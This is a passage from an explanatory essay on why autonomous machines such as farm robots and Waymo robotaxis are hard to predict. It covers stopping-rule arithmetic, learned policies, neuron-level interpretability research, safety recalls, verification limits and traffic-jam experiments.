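2. It uses the forecasts to simulate each candidate a few seconds ahead.
3. It adds up the costs of each one, such as closeness to people, delay, crushed plants and hard braking.
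4. It carries out the first fraction of a second of the cheapest candidate, then starts again with fresh data.

Engineers call this *model predictive control*. In self-driving cars it fits a modular design, in which learned components can handle perception while an explicit model handles decisions. Sifakis and colleagues say Waymo and Baidu's Apollo use modular designs, and they consider such cars explainable to some extent because engineers can study each module separately.

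Engineers can read the costs and, if they have logged the inputs, recompute any past choice. Predicting a choice is harder because it depends on how the costs compare. Suppose a worker blocks the lane. Waiting costs 5, while going around through the beans costs 3 for crushed plants and 1 for lost time, so the tractor goes around. If the farmer raises the bean price by half, the detour costs 5.5 and the tractor waits. Updating the bean price therefore changes how the tractor behaves around people.

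### A stopping rule worked through

A weeding robot has to either drive on or stop. Its designer gives hitting a person a cost of 10,000 and a delay a cost of 5, and assumes that driving on with a person ahead means hitting them. If *P* is the probability that a person is ahead, the robot should stop when

*P* × 10,000 > 5, that is, when *P* > 0.0005

The threshold for stopping is a chance of 1 in 2,000, or *P* = 0.0005. The robot drives on at *P* = 0.0004, where the expected harm is 4, and stops at *P* = 0.0006, where it is 6. The rule is transparent, and a farm worker could check the arithmetic.

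However, *P* comes from a learned detector, combined with an assumption about how often people are in the way. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 100 and never reports a person who isn't there. It now reports nobody. The remaining chance that someone is ahead depends on how likely that was before the robot looked:

| Place | Chance of a person before looking | *P* after the detector finds nobody | Expected cost of driving on | Action |
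|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far end of the field | 1 in 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | Drive on |
| Ordinary row | 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | 1 | Drive on |
| Row where people are working | 1 in 10 | 0.0011 | 11 | Stop |

The detector gives the same output in all three places, but the robot stops in only one. If a low sun raises the miss rate to 5 per cent, *P* in the ordinary row rises to 0.000505 and the robot stops there as well.

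The designer therefore knows what the robot will do at every value of *P*, but cannot predict which value the software will compute in a particular row. A new version of the detector can also change all the places where the robot stops, even if the rule stays the same.

The uncertainty wrapper guaranteed a limit of 0.72 per cent for traffic signs, which is about 14 times the threshold of 0.05 per cent, so a robot that used it as *P* would never move. Guaranteeing 0.05 per cent at the same confidence takes about 13,800 independent test cases without an error.

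### Policies learned from examples or rewards

In *imitation learning*, engineers record people doing a task and train a network to return the same actions in the same situations. In *reinforcement learning*, the network tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a score called a reward. Training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely. The simulated drivers that learned mainly by practising against each other are a recent example. An engineer can read the recordings or the reward formula, but the rule the network learns is as unreadable as the weed detector's.

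Robot arms are among the most closely studied examples of imitation. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) worked with π0.5, a *vision-language-action model* that takes in camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements. They trained it further on a real arm for seven tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 160 of 210 attempts.

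The choice of reward can change what a policy learns in ways its designers did not intend. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 7,285 questions about cause and effect in traffic scenes, such as whether the car would still have driven on if the light had been red. One general-purpose model scored 66 per cent, while OpenREAD and UniDrive-VLA, two driving models built on it, scored 64 and 55 per cent. Chembu and colleagues attribute the gap between the two driving models entirely to their rewards. They found the largest losses where the reward tied the model's reasoning to familiar driving paths, and the smallest where it graded answers separately. The explanation is plausible, but "entirely" is too strong for a comparison of so few models, because driving models usually differ in more than their rewards.

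### End-to-end models that also write reasons

An *end-to-end* model uses one network to turn sensor data into a planned path, so engineers may have no separate situation model to inspect. Some of these models also produce reasoning in words. For example, *WorkDrive* (2026), a system for driving through roadworks, takes three camera frames and the path driven so far. It first generates a short text about what matters in the scene, then selects one of five steering intentions, from "go straight" to a sharp turn, and finally returns 15 points of the future path.

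NVIDIA's Alpamayo models also return a text and a path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) introduced the first model, for rare and dangerous traffic situations, and NVIDIA (2026) has since applied the models to robot navigation. A vehicle has little computing power and little time, and NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) addresses how to run such models within those limits.

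Experiments suggest that the path a driving model plans often does not follow from its written reasoning, so an engineer may not be able to explain the decision by reading that text. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the written reasoning from driving models hardly changed the quality of their plans, but removing information about the vehicle's own state and route reduced it sharply.

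In one traffic scene, Chembu and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with texts that called for contradictory behaviour. Alpamayo-1.5's planned path never changed, and OpenREAD's stayed the same as long as the model had its camera images. A result from one scene shows only that a plan can stay the same when the reasoning text changes. The researchers also compared how well all 13 models answered questions with how accurately they planned, and found almost no correlation (−0.1), although with so few models a moderate correlation could still exist.

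The way engineers produce the training texts may be part of the cause. In *XCoT-VLA* (2026), software identifies what the car did in a recorded drive, for example slowing to a halt. Vision-language models then generate the reason that best fits the scene. The recording does not include the driver's actual reason, and the same movement can have several causes. A model trained on these pairs of movements and reasons learns to write a plausible reason for a path, which it can do without using that reason to choose the path.

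Alpamayo's developers used reinforcement learning to make the text consistent with the driving. This prevents the car from driving on after generating text that says it will stop, but it does not make the text the cause of the stop. The text might still help someone who checks the car's behaviour afterwards.

### Why a learned policy resists reading

A single line of program code can hold the stopping distance, but a neural network usually spreads what it has learned over many *neurons*, small units that each compute one number, their *activation*. This *distributed representation* makes it hard to locate a piece of information by removing parts of the network. Grant and colleagues switched off individual features inside five robot models. In 28 to 92 per cent of the combinations of concept and task, the robot performed as before, probably because other features carried the same information.

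Learned policies can also react strongly to small changes in their input. In a study by Grant and colleagues, a trained policy put a can of soup into a basket on command, but put it on the floor when the researchers moved the basket five centimetres to the left. They also cite a benchmark in which moving the objects slightly cut the success rate of two other robot models to zero, and that of π0.5 to 38 per cent at best. In such cases, an engineer who has watched the robot succeed a hundred times still can't predict what it will do if the objects move slightly.

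A common reason is a *shortcut*, a rule that works on the training data but isn't the intended one. If the basket always stood in the same place during training, "go to the basket" and "go to that place" earned the same score, and the recordings don't show which rule the network learned. A shortcut can also make a network ignore its instructions. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials, compared with 26 of 30 when they asked for it normally. The model was already choosing what to do from the picture, so the word "not" had no effect.

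To look for shortcuts inside the network, the researchers recorded the activations of π0.5 during one task and wrote them over those from another. In 99.6 per cent of 1,968 simulated runs, the robot followed the path from the recorded task. If the recorded activations stood for "pick up the cup", it should have looked for the cup in the new scene. On the real arm, it switched to the recorded task in all 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. When the researchers then moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the gripper closed at the old position in all 50 trials, even if nothing was there.

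This is strong evidence that the overwritten layers hold fixed coordinates, but weaker evidence that the policy as a whole ignores visual input. The researchers overwrote late layers of the part that generates movements, which one would expect to represent a movement rather than an object such as a cup. When they left those layers unchanged, the real arm went to the moved object. The effect was also much weaker in two other models, SmolVLA (52 per cent) and GR00T N1.5 (57 per cent). The soup on the floor is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the overwriting is, though the overwriting helps to explain how the shortcut works.

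### How much of a network researchers can now read

*Interpretability* researchers study a network's internal numbers, called activations, to work out what it computes. For years, most of them believed that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts, so they trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite the activations as a longer list of cleaner features, with only a few active at a time. Several studies from 2026 challenge this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's computation can be described with as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features.

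Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates that about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and notes that the figures depend on what counts as a single job.

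Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different language model in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they examined, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Another model, given only a description, could predict whether the neuron would fire on a passage with 95 per cent accuracy in a test against random text.

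Anthropic's results from November 2026 suggest the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented concepts related to the fact. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text, which generally worked better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

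However, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open language models with the same allowance of 2.9 per cent extra error and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 per token (a word or part of a word). Even if every neuron had a clear label, no engineer could read through that many for one word, let alone for a day's output.

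Wood and Rebera claim that almost every system trained on large amounts of data is opaque *in principle*, partly because nobody oversaw which rules the training produced. The neuron studies count against this, since researchers can apparently read parts of a rule that nobody wrote. Their other claim, that such systems are opaque *in practice*, is still easy to defend because each token involves 286,000 neurons.

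Interpreting a network's internals also doesn't guarantee that researchers can predict its behaviour. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that interpretability research set out partly to anticipate problems before they appear. A description that fits a neuron's activity on existing text reveals little about its activity in unfamiliar situations. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose models completely and now concentrates on monitoring them and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

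#### From language models to machines that move

Most of this evidence concerns language models, but Cammarata also studied image models, which are closer to a weed detector. Almost no neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image network, had been easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were easy to interpret. If the neurons in a weed detector were as easy to interpret, engineers could check whether it responds to a kneeling person or to a bright jacket.

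Results are much more limited for policies that control movement. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) showed that researchers could change a robot's speed and lifting height by adjusting neurons. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) still described the field as "significantly underexplored". *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (October 2026) noted that such interventions often have weak or inconsistent effects, or change something other than the target.

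Robots built on language models probably inherit some of those models' interpretable neurons. Grant and colleagues used the late layers of each language-capable model to identify, with over 99 per cent accuracy, what kind of instruction the robot had received. Yet the robots often acted on the picture regardless of the instruction. An engineer who finds information in a network therefore still has to test whether it affects the robot's action.

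Movement also tolerates less error than text. The language-model studies count a small average error as a success, but a small error at the moment of gripping makes a robot drop the can. When Grant and colleagues replaced activations in π0.5 with a simplified version that kept more than 95 per cent of their variation, the robot's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent. The simplification had averaged over the 50 positions in each planned movement, which blurred the difference between approaching an object and handling it. A version that treated each position separately kept the success rate at about 81 per cent.

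### Putting a price on harm

The stopping rule is a simple case of *automated risk reasoning*, in which a machine estimates during operation how likely and how serious each possible harm is, and compares its options on that basis. Engineers traditionally do this work at design time by listing the hazards and building in a protection against each one. Sifakis and colleagues consider this infeasible for autonomous systems because their environments are too complex, and point to methods that move part of the work to run time.

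People still have to assign a number to each bad outcome, and those numbers are value judgements. A designer who sets a collision at 10,000 and a delay at 5 is treating one collision as being as bad as 2,000 delays. Doubling the number for a collision halves the threshold to 0.00025, and no measurement can determine which number is right. Combining the outcomes in a single sum also hides the fact that the farm worker bears the risk of injury while the farmer gains from punctual weeding.

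The rule covers one decision at a time, which can hide the total risk. If the robot drives on at *P* = 0.0004 in 100 separate encounters a day, and *P* is accurate, it will drive on with a person ahead about once every 25 days. A designer who accepts the risk of each decision might not accept that rate.

Value judgements also enter before the software compares possible actions. *Autonomics* (Harel, Marron and Sifakis, 2019) describes a *goal management* function, which selects the goals that matter in the current situation, and a separate planning function, which works out how to reach them. In the paper's example, a safety problem threatens a factory vehicle's urgent, expensive delivery, and the business and legal interests of the company that built the vehicle complicate the choice further. Harel, Marron and Sifakis also expect autonomous systems to adjust their goals over time through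 learning, so an engineer who reviewed a system's priorities before deployment may find different ones a year later.

Wood and Rebera doubt that rules or training can capture everything relevant. A military system may correctly identify an enemy combatant and still miss the reasons not to attack. They conclude that people with good practical judgement must decide when and how to use such systems. They argue partly that engineers would probably have programmed this judgement already if it could be written down. That is less convincing for learned policies, which acquire skills that nobody could write down. It remains open whether moral judgement is one of those skills, though a robot that ignores the word "not" is a reason for doubt.

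### The people who remain involved

Pittman (2024) explains in *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* that scales of autonomy usually have five or ten levels. Most run from no autonomy to full autonomy. In between, a person is *in the loop* if the machine has to wait for their approval, and *on the loop* if it acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. The farmer watching six robots on a tablet is on the loop.

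A machine's stated level of autonomy describes its design. Pittman points out that the machine may act more or less independently in operation than that level indicates, and that nobody had a way to measure its independence by watching it. Pittman proposes comparing the machine's actions with a table of human actions, but reports no experiment.

A person in or on the loop may still have little control. Wood and Rebera note that the person may not understand the system, may be unable to follow everything it does, may react too slowly, or may trust it too readily. Reaction time alone is a serious limit in a field. If the farmer needs two seconds to notice a problem and press stop, a tractor moving at three metres a second will have travelled six metres by then.

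In *remote assistance*, a person elsewhere helps only when the tractor's software finds no acceptable action, for example because a hose lies across the lane. The tractor stops and sends pictures and a question to that person, who might confirm that the hose is safe to cross or draw a way around it. The software then checks the answer against the tractor's sensors and carries it out. In *remote driving*, the person steers over the data link, so a delay in the connection delays the steering.

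Remote assistance works only if the software detects that it needs help. If the detector confidently misses the kneeling worker, the tractor will not request help. Even when it does, its own policy still has to make the urgent decision of where to stop safely before anyone answers.

The number of assistants sets another limit. Suppose 60 machines each send one question an hour and each answer takes two minutes. That makes two hours of work every hour, which four assistants can easily handle. If all 60 machines send questions at once, as many of Waymo's cars did during a blackout in San Francisco, the last one waits half an hour for its answer. Even when waits are short, the tractor's next action depends partly on who answers, because two assistants may judge the same hose differently.

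## Why designers cannot list the situations in advance

Suppose that the tractor's maker writes down every situation the tractor could meet on the field, runs each one in a simulator and records what the tractor does. With a complete list, the maker could predict the tractor's behaviour without having to read its learned policy. There are four reasons to doubt that anyone could finish such a list:

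1. There are too many situations to test one by one.
2. Designers do not know which contextual elements matter for a task, or in which combinations.
3. The surroundings keep producing elements that nobody thought of.
4. For some situations, people have not settled what the right behaviour is.

These reasons are not equally strong. Waymo's driverless taxis provide useful field evidence. Waymo must report safety defects to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed recalls over school buses, flooded lanes, construction zones, closed freeway lanes and police hand signals. It usually carries out these recalls by updating the cars' software rather than bringing them to a garage.

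### Counting the situations

The tractor's designers might describe a situation by 20 contextual elements, such as soil moisture, light, slope and the distance to the nearest person. If each element has five possible values, the number of situations is

5^20 ≈ 9.5 × 10^13

A simulator running a million situations a second would take about three years to test them all. With 30 elements there are 9.3 × 10^20 situations, which would take the same simulator about 30 million years. Faster computers help little, because a machine a thousand times as fast could handle only four more elements in the same time.

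The choice of 20 elements and five values is arbitrary. Some combinations cannot occur, such as dust blowing off flooded soil. If only one combination in a thousand were possible, the simulator could test every situation with 20 elements in little more than a day, but 30 elements would still take almost 30,000 years. However, five values describe a distance only roughly, and a snapshot leaves out what happened a moment earlier, which affects the tracker and the forecasts. If a situation consists of two successive snapshots, 20 elements give about 9 × 10^27 situations, which would take nearly 300 trillion years to test.

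A machine can be predictable even when it has a very large number of possible inputs. A processor that multiplies two 64-bit whole numbers accepts about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs. Nobody could test every pair, but engineers can predict the result for any of them because they know the rule that covers them all.

The number of situations therefore matters only where no readable rule covers many of them at once. A learned policy has no such rule, and even moving a basket five centimetres can change what it does. Some test methods cover only combinations of two or three values, which greatly reduces the number of cases, but they can miss a failure that occurs only when four or five elements coincide.

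### Finding out which elements matter

Adler and colleagues call context awareness the main challenge for many autonomous systems, including self-driving cars. It is difficult partly because measuring an element does not show how it matters to a task. The tractor can measure soil moisture, slope and the level in its sprayer tank. Going downhill on wet soil with a full tank, it may need much more room to stop than any one of these conditions would require. The same three elements may hardly matter when it chooses which row to spray next. Designers therefore cannot decide which elements are relevant by considering each one separately.

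*Data-driven context modelling* uses recorded data to suggest combinations of contextual elements. Engineers pick a task, log the elements each time the machine performs it, and have software search for combinations that coincide with a change in the outcome. People then judge which combinations make sense.

This works well for pairs of elements but soon runs short of data. Suppose that the tractor logs 20 elements at 10,000 stops, and that all values are equally common and independent of each other:

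| Elements that must coincide | Combinations of values | Stops at which each one occurs, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,750 | 400 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 80 |
| 4 | about 3 million | 16 |

If the tractor overshoots only when four particular elements coincide, the engineers have about 16 stops in which to notice it. They will also find meaningless patterns, because a statistical test that gives a false alarm once in 1,000 cases would flag about 140 harmless combinations of three elements. More data would ease both problems but would not reveal the effect of an element that nobody logged.

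A software update can also make an element relevant where it wasn't before. In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and a hinged stop sign extends from its side. Some Waymo cars stopped or slowed but then drove on too early.

Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

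The designers knew about school buses, stop arms and blocked vehicles, but they evidently did not foresee that a change to the predictions would activate an old feature beside a stopped school bus. A correct list of situations and responses written in July 2025 would have been wrong by late September.

The new version reached most cars in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such incidents and found the cause. By 17 November, all 3,067 affected cars had corrected software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the error and no collisions.

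*System Design in the Era of IoT* (Sifakis, 2018) explains that standards for critical systems avoid such surprises by forbidding changes after a product goes on sale. Aircraft makers stockpile enough microprocessors for about 50 years of production. A similar ban would have prevented Waymo's August error, but it would also have left every earlier error in the software.

Waymo's correction may have been incomplete. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the school-bus incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

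Officials began asking about the correction the week after Waymo completed it. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf about a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 incidents and said it wanted the cars off the road when children travel to and from school. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, mentions six more incidents in Atlanta and Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

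The incidents after the update suggest that Waymo had not removed every cause, and NHTSA has yet to establish what the remaining causes are. Although most incidents came after the update, this does not show that it made things worse. The faulty version was in wide use for only about two months before the update, so if NHTSA counted incidents for much longer afterwards, most could fall in the later period even at a lower rate.

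### Situations that nobody listed

Kabir and Papadopoulos write in *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems* that a traffic system of connected self-driving cars has no finite set of configurations. They conclude that any failure model engineers build in advance will probably be incomplete. They therefore see little use, for such systems, in methods where engineers prepare a safety argument for every foreseeable scenario and the machines select the matching one during operation. On the vegetable field, for example, a harvester borrowed from a neighbour could behave in ways that none of the four makers had allowed for.

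Once a maker has dealt with the common situations, rare ones account for most of the remaining risk. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about 2 million a week, according to School Transportation News' *NHTSA Investigates Autonomous Waymo Rides After Illegal School Bus Passing*. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of unusual situation, each of which comes up once in 100 million miles on average. A million miles of testing would turn up about ten. The fleet would then meet about 20 unusual situations a week, nearly all of a kind that the tests had missed. Even after 100 million miles, about 370 of the 1,000 kinds would not have come up.

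In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan expects Waymo to solve such problems as they come, "recall by recall". In the example, if Waymo corrected each kind of situation after it first appeared, the cars would still meet unfamiliar ones at 37 per cent of the original rate after 100 million miles. The rate would fall faster if one correction covered several related kinds. Updates that introduce new errors, like the August release, would slow progress.

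Waymo's problems on freeways show how hard it can be to correct a system's behaviour even in a familiar kind of situation. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in April 2026 in which cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into scheduled construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo, the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

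Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car down when it may be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned roadworks and gave its remote assistants more ways to help. The cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Shortly afterwards, a car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned the cars from its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" to public safety, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles,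 apparently its entire driverless fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem Waymo could not yet fix, and the other concerned officers directing traffic by hand.

Most of these situations were not new to the designers, which weakens them as evidence that the surroundings produce elements nobody listed. School buses, roadworks and police officers appear in any driver's handbook, and Waymo's software already had some way of handling most of them:

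| Situation | What the software could already do | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| School bus with its stop arm out | Stop for the bus | It gave priority to getting out of the way |
| Flooded lane on a fast road | Detect the water | The car might slow down without stopping |
| Freeway construction zone | Recognise some zones | It missed the zone or gave priority to other hazards |
| Officer directing traffic | Follow the officer's signals | Something temporarily obstructed the officer |

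NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the flooding defect. The software had detected the water, so this is a clear example of an inadequate response to a listed element.

A designer can list "construction zone" without listing every way workers may arrange cones, signs and gaps. The cars probably failed on particular arrangements within a category the designers knew about. This supports the arguments from counting and relevance more than the argument from openness.

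The rolling roadblock is a better example of openness. A police officer drives slowly from side to side across all the lanes to hold back traffic, for instance while colleagues clear debris ahead. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but slowed down and stayed behind the police car on first encountering it. A person can respond well to a situation nobody had listed, and a learned system might too if it generalised as well as a person does. Openness means that any list will be incomplete, but not that the machine will fail in every situation missing from it.

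### When nobody has settled the right behaviour

One of the November recalls followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the software by 6 November, before filing the recall.

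Rivers says the cars fail to stay stopped for police hand signals. It is sensible for a car to treat a signal to stop as holding until the officer cancels it. The same rule would be dangerous for a signal to go, because the officer may change it while a lorry blocks the car's view. Hogan also asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if the officer sends it onto a freeway it is not allowed to use. Engineers cannot test whether a response is correct until someone has answered such questions.

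The school-bus rule is much clearer, but people still need to define the behaviour. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for information about cars that pass a bus while it is preparing to load or unload passengers, doing so, or finishing, or at any time with the stop arm out. Waymo's recall covered cars that drove on too early while the lights were flashing or the arm was out. A car that passes a bus just before either signal appears could fall within NHTSA's definition but outside Waymo's.

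In several of the failures, each goal was reasonable but the goals were poorly ranked. A car should avoid blocking a bus, and it should stay put while children are getting off. On a freeway, it should avoid hazards and keep out of construction zones. With 20 such goals, there are 190 pairs that could conflict. The right order of priority can depend on the situation, so a fixed order would settle every conflict but might settle some wrongly. A closed lane is normally forbidden, but it may be the safest place for a car that a truck is about to hit from behind.

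People also disagree about how good the behaviour has to be. Before deciding on the school-bus recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The Austin school district wanted the cars off the road at school times. A car that illegally passed buses half as often as human drivers do would be an improvement on them but would still break the law.

The field with four makers has no regulator to define an equivalent of the school-bus rule. Kabir and Papadopoulos note that engineers can derive safety requirements for a car's components from those for the whole car, but a transport system of many independent cars has no overall requirements to start from. Neither does the field, so the farmer and the four makers would have to agree on the rules themselves.

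### The failures and the fleet's overall record

Waymo itself estimates that its cars have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that Rivers repeats. Even if the estimate is accurate, it is compatible with everything in the recall reports. Waymo knew of no collisions from the school-bus error and reported none from the closed-lane incidents in November. The errors were also rare. The 12 school-bus citations fall within about seven weeks, or one for every 1.2 million miles at 2 million miles a week. The true rate was probably higher, because the police do not see every violation.

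From a fleet's good average record, an insurer can estimate how many crashes it will have next year without being able to describe any of them. That may be enough for many decisions, such as whether to allow robotaxis in a city at all. It is less useful to a construction crew, whose risk depends on the few miles that cars drive through roadworks. The risk there could be high even if the average over all miles is low, which helps to explain why California banned the cars from freeways while letting them continue on other roads.

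The average also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Cars with the same software can all make the same mistake, while human drivers make most of theirs separately. Five cars entered the Phoenix construction zones in one day in April, and seven made a similar error in the Bay Area in one day in May. Investigators are also examining a more serious case, in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica in January 2026.

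### What theory adds

Undecidability, a result from theoretical computer science, seems to strengthen the argument. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to almost any question about what programs compute. So no tool can correctly determine, for every possible controller, whether its code will keep the machine away from people.

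These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but a particular program may still be analysable. It is easy to work out what an irrigation valve with one threshold will do, for example. The theorems also assume unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A typical detector network performs a fixed number of operations on each picture and then stops. In principle, engineers could check every state of a real controller, but a gigabyte of memory has 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, so in practice they face the counting problem again.

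The other result concerns the *computational hardness* of checking neural networks. Many networks use neurons that pass on a positive input unchanged (on) and return zero otherwise (off). Researchers have proved that deciding whether any input in a given range leads to a forbidden output is *NP-complete* for these networks. No known method solves every problem in this class in a reasonable time as the problems grow. A network is easy to check once we know which neurons are on, because it reduces to a linear formula, but 300 such neurons have 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, on-off patterns.

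This result concerns the worst case. Software that verifies networks can often rule out huge numbers of patterns at once, especially for small networks and narrow ranges of input. Both results limit what engineers can establish about all inputs together, but an engineer can still run a detector on one particular picture to see what it returns.

Even with unlimited computing power, verification would face a more basic difficulty. Sifakis explains that it needs a faithful model of the system and a precise statement of the property to check, but requirements are usually written in everyday language. To prove that a detector never misses a kneeling worker, engineers would need a mathematical definition of which pictures contain one. They trained the detector on examples because nobody could write such a definition.

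Sifakis concludes that essential properties of autonomous systems cannot be guaranteed at design time, and recommends verification for small systems where it is practical. Designers can still guarantee some properties. Suppose the tractor's policy outputs a speed *v* and a short written program passes on the smaller of *v* and 3 metres a second. If that program and the motor work correctly, the commanded speed never exceeds 3 metres a second in any of the 9.5 × 10^13 situations or in any unlisted one. The proof takes one line and does not depend on how the policy works. No equally simple program can guarantee that the tractor stays clear of people, because it would first have to detect them.

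The same problem arises in groups of machines. Kabir and Papadopoulos give the example of a production cell in which three robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot has a tool for each job, and any of the tools can break. This gives each robot 8 possible conditions and the group 8 × 8 × 8 = 512. When a tool breaks, a controller may reassign the jobs, so the designers cannot say in advance which robot will be drilling at a given time.

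Designers can still say when the cell is able to work. It needs a different robot for each job, which is possible in 247 of the 512 conditions. In the other 265, it has to stop. The cell is small enough for an engineer to check every condition in advance, but Kabir and Papadopoulos instead have a program check the requirement while the cell is running, which also suits systems with too many configurations to list. The program can be right only if the robots report their broken tools correctly.

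## What changes when several autonomous systems interact

The three robots in the production cell share a controller that assigns their jobs. In the vegetable field, each machine decides for itself and has to adjust to the others' decisions. This can lead to emergent behaviour, in which the group does something that no machine does alone.

Traffic jams are a good example to start with, because researchers have produced them on purpose and measured them.

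### Jams without an obstacle

In dense traffic, a driver who brakes slightly forces the driver behind to brake too. Each following driver reacts a moment late and has to brake a little harder than the one ahead, until a car further back stops. Cars then leave the front of the jam while others join the back, so the jam travels backwards even though the cars only move forwards.

In 2008, a group of Japanese physicists reported that 22 cars on a 230-metre circular track had formed a jam with no junction or obstacle to cause it. The group then looked for the number of cars at which jams begin. For *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013) laid out a 314-metre circular track in a baseball stadium in Nagoya. Students drove between 10 and 40 identical cars around it at a target speed of 30 kilometres an hour, while a laser scanner in the middle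 recorded the cars' positions.

With 25 cars, traffic flowed freely. Jams formed in sessions with 28 to 34 cars, although traffic also flowed freely at times with 28 and 30 cars. In one session with 30 cars, a cluster of stopped cars moved backwards at about 20 kilometres an hour, roughly as fast as jams do on real expressways. The threshold for jams, between 25 and 28 cars, also fits expressway data when adjusted for the longer gaps drivers need at higher speeds.

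These results come mostly from the second day. On the first day the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not vary more as the track filled up, even with 40 cars. Tadaki and colleagues left out the first day's main sessions because the drivers did not seem to be driving at the speed they wanted. That is reasonable, but it means the threshold applies to one style of driving and would probably move if the cars behaved differently.

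### One controlled car against the jam

Stern, Cui and colleagues repeated the experiment in Arizona with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circle (*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, 2017). After a jam formed, they had one car hold a steady speed close to the average of the traffic and slow down only for safety, instead of closing every gap and braking again. The gap in front of it absorbed the stopping and starting of the cars ahead, so the cars behind it had less reason to brake.

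They tried this in three ways. The table compares the period when the jam first appeared with the best period under control.

| Who controlled the car's speed | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Hard braking | Cars passing per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, with a target speed set from outside | −80.8% | −42.5% | −98.6% | +14.1% |
| A trained driver, with a target speed set from outside | −49.5% | −22.1% | −76.2% | +9.8% |
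| Software that worked out the target speed itself | −54.7% | −28.1% | −74.4% | −2.5% |

In the first run, the same target speed gave different results within a few minutes. The best setting was 7.5 metres a second. When the researchers raised it to 8, the car's target speed was higher than the speed of the traffic around it, and the jam came back. Returning to 7.5 reduced the variation in speed again, but only to 1.14 metres a second, compared with 0.64 the first time.

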